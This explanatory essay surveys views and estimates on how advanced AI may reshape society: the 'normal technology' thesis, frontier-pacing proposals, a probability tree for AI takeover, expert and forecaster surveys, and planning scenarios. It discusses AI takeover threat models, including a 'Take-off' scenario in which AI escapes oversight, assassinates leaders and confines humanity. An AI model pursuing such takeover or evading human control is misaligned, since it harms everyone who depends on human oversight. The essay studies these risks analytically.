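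Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. This fits Google DeepMind's report that most of its code changes still needed a person, but conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that competition will force companies to drop human oversight. Each view could be right about different industries. An airline has good reason to pay for supervision, because a single crash can cost more than it would save in years without it, while a company that writes advertisements can tolerate many mistakes.

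"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent and recommends preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse. It warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, a law that let only a few companies develop advanced AI might help those companies dominate everyone else.

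### How the view has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that normal technologies can still be dramatic and unpredictable. They also wrote that disappointment with one new model, OpenAI's GPT-5, was a poor reason to agree with them. This is consistent with their original argument, which was about how slowly people adopt AI and did not require AI to stop improving.

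A more important change came in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, and that people should take this possibility seriously. The 2025 essay had simply rejected scenarios of very rapid progress. The new condition makes his view easier to defend, but it leaves open whether such a discontinuity will happen, which was much of what he and his opponents disagreed about.

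He still holds the rest of the framework. In the same talk, he argued that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he described a future in which people and AI are superintelligent together. He defended the framework again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view as three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed, so someone could agree that AI is heading towards superintelligence but expect it to take fifty years. The evidence from 2026 supports the direction more clearly than the speed, especially the predicted speed of social change.

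A slow transition might not last. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what would come after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. Their forecast covers the next few decades, and any of the other outcomes could still happen after that.

AI might also stop improving without anyone stopping it. Genewein and colleagues think current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. Even then, the cost of running existing AI would keep falling, which would lead to what they call "cognitive industrialization", the mass production of mental work. Jobs that AI could not do would become bottlenecks. Companies would try to automate them, but as long as they failed, the people who did those jobs would have bargaining power. A permanent limit on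 AI's abilities could therefore protect people from gradual disempowerment even if AI became almost free. It would protect them less from a dictator, because AI could read everyone's messages without being superintelligent.

### Slowing down on purpose

In late 2026 two leading AI companies proposed to limit their own progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

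*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. A small effect is to be expected because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not agreed to wait. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to make the model much safer, but it gives the rest of the world hardly any extra time to prepare.

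On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan is for staged progress, and a limit would become a permanent cap only if the safeguards never proved good enough.

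Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at a task. A company could then make its AI much better at hacking, for example, without lowering its perplexity.

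A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, but it would weaken every year as algorithms improved. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to between a third and a sixth each year. At that rate, after five years a company that obeyed a fixed limit could train a model that would originally have needed between 243 (3⁵) and 7,776 (6⁵) times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold AI at the same level, and as it fell, more companies and universities would have enough computing power to exceed it.

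Disempowerment would tend to last, because people who had lost their influence would have little means of regaining it. A cap on AI capabilities would need constant effort, and one successful defector could end it. It would be most likely to last if the major powers all feared superintelligence more than they feared one another and could verify that nobody was cheating.

Verification need not create a new world ruler. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries but relies on governments to act on what it finds. It therefore threatens no one's freedom, but a determined government can defy it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

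## How likely is each outcome, and what do the estimates rest on?

No one has seen a civilisation build superintelligence, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of each outcome by counting past cases. Instead, some split an outcome into steps and give each step a probability, and others ask many people for their estimates.

### A tree with four steps

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the first method. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Their tree has four steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have gone the way the tree describes:

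- p₁: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its aims are misaligned from the start.
- p₄: its aims are good at first, but it cannot correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

Doom can follow from bad aims at the start or from good aims that go wrong:

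p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of one half, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the overall estimates of well-known people, from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to above 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. They warn readers not to attribute the values for the steps to those people. The tree shows that people with similar overall estimates can expect very different futures, but it can't be used to judge who is right, because they chose the values to match those estimates. In the table below, the probabilities for the steps are Growiec and Prettner's, and the last four columns are calculated from them.

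| Growiec and Prettner's label | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | AI arrives but does not take over | Takeover that goes well | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

Someone with the second set of beliefs expects people to stay in charge, and someone with the third expects a kind machine ruler. In the tree, a kind ruler is a good outcome. A reader who considers it disempowerment can add the last two columns, which raises the third total from 15 to 80 per cent.

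The steps also differ in how much they affect the total. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a probability of one half. Halving the chance of a takeover halves the total, from 18.8 to 9.4 per cent. Halving the chance of misalignment at the start lowers it only to 15.6 per cent, because an AI that starts out with good aims can still go wrong later. Even if developers always got the aims right at first, the total would still be 12.5 per cent.

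All the existential risk in this tree comes from a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk should be higher. Their definition of "takeover" includes people voluntarily handing over decisions to save money, which covers much of gradual disempowerment. It does not include a dictator with obedient AI or terrorists who use AI to design a disease.

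Suppose, again only for illustration, that such disasters have a 20 per cent chance of happening if transformative AI arrives and does not take over. Including them raises the "Radically Agnostic" total by 5 percentage points, to 23.75 per cent, and the "Machines of Loving Grace" total by 14 points, to 33.5 per cent. Including them matters most to people who think a takeover is unlikely, because they assign more probability to worlds where people could still misuse AI.

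### Asking AI researchers

The best-known survey figure comes from a recurring survey of people who publish at leading AI venues, which Katja Grace runs for the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 the survey went to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so quoting only the median hides how much the respondents disagreed.

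Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that such questions are framed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Two other versions of the question also produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

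Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the result. But these respondents were estimating something they had hardly considered, which is a reason not to rely on the number too heavily. AI Impacts regards the answers as rough guesses. It ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ*.

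A different group can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of a public event at Harvard was asked a nearly identical question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. But 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. They may largely repeat what people have already written.

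*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Its survey asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and nearly as many named the concentration of power. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

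These results are compatible with a median of 5 per cent, because someone can think there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The open question therefore shows what researchers worry about, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Its response rate was also lower, at about 4 per cent of those invited, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts.

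### Asking forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round held in May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant. The figures rise to 5 and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

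We can't compare these numbers directly with the AI Impacts median, because this definition of catastrophe excludes a bloodless takeover but includes a disease that killed a tenth of humanity, even if society recovered completely.

The panel also considered less extreme outcomes. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering about as much as electricity by 2040, a 24 per cent chance of mattering as much as agriculture, and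 an 11 per cent chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. Those answers don't show whether the experts expected people or machines to be in charge, because the question was about how much AI would change the world.

Other surveys cover still more harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about risks ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026) worried that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. But hardly anyone has asked a large group how likely partnership, merger or succession is. The poll on Tegmark's scenarios covered some of these outcomes, but its best-known result is about which outcome people preferred.

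Short-term forecasts can be checked against what happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33 per cent on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasts for 2025 did better on test scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If experts do tend to underestimate the pace of progress, their estimates for the rapid scenario deserve more weight.

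Forecasters' good short-term records are only indirect evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning about the prediction site Metaculus, where users earn points for accuracy. Users can safely predict that humanity will survive, because if it doesn't, the points won't matter to anyone.

### What separates optimists from pessimists

*Why They Disagree* examines the reasons behind such estimates instead of the numbers. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. Two people checked 200 of the arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

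The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82 per cent of the resulting 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

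| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AIs can stop bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | Countermeasures have followed past inventions | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagreed mostly about how AI will develop and what effects it will have, and much less about present facts or which outcomes are desirable. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

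Optimists also differ in their reasons. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future, which means a low p₁ in Growiec and Prettner's tree. Others argued that machines will lack dangerous drives because people design them, which would lower p₂ or p₃. Rapid progress would be a strong reason for the first group to worry, but not necessarily for the second.

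The guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts, and 76 per cent of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the language models had to fill in. But the researchers cite independent support for the main finding. In an earlier project, sceptics and worried experts spent months discussing their differences, which also turned out to be mainly about predictions and causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the likelihood of existential catastrophe. They were much closer, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing at some point in the next thousand years. So they disagreed partly about when things might go wrong, and how badly.

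### Scenarios that are not forecasts

A forecast estimates how likely something is, while a planning scenario supposes that it happens so that people can test their decisions against it. A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely, so the fact that people plan for it doesn't show how likely it is.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five planning scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ mainly in how quickly AI improves and how few organisations control its development.

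- Plateau: AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow jobs.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight.
- Diplomacy: a serious AI incident slows development and leads countries to negotiate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage.
- Take-off: AI improves itself until people can no longer oversee it.

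Each scenario has two endings. Take-off, for example, ends either in abundance under machine-led government or in a takeover.

The Centre for Future Generations built these scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The factors allow 512 combinations, and the team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It said it left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because [such a world] is unlikely". The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

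The summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* nevertheless calls futures without major disruption "unlikely". The scenarios cannot support this forecast, because the team chose them partly for their usefulness. It needs separate evidence, such as the summary's point that even existing AI could change work and culture a great deal.

Planning scenarios can also be unrealistic on purpose. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, leaves out new government policies so that officials can try out policies in each scenario. A forecaster, by contrast, would have to guess what governments will do.

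### Do details make a story too convincing?

In the Take-off scenario's worse ending, bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of leaders within a day in early 2032. The AIs responsible have clashing goals, so they build a joint successor to pursue a compromise. It keeps people in comfortable safe zones, and by 2196 only 220 million are left. These details make the story easier to picture, but each one lowers the chance that the whole story is right. If a story had twenty details and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 12 per cent chance of coming true.

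People often judge a story more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can never be more likely together than either is alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. A vivid account of an AI takeover or a utopia could mislead readers in the same way.

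Critics can make the opposite mistake by rejecting a general claim because one version of it sounds far-fetched. Kilian and colleagues' dimensions allow about 15 million futures, so almost any fully described future is very unlikely, including whichever one happens. Even if a takeover using drones sounds far-fetched, an AI could take over without them, and the chance of a takeover is the combined chance of all the ways it could happen.

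Stories can also correct estimates that are too low. Someone who can't think of any way for AI to gain power may put the chance near zero, and one plausible route is a good reason to reconsider. Avin (2024) notes that expert predictions often fail because of biases, partial perspectives and unnoticed feedback, and suggests that workshops, scenarios and role-play can help if they are realistic and draw on data. In a role-play, someone playing a government or a rival company can object that they would have prevented the next step.
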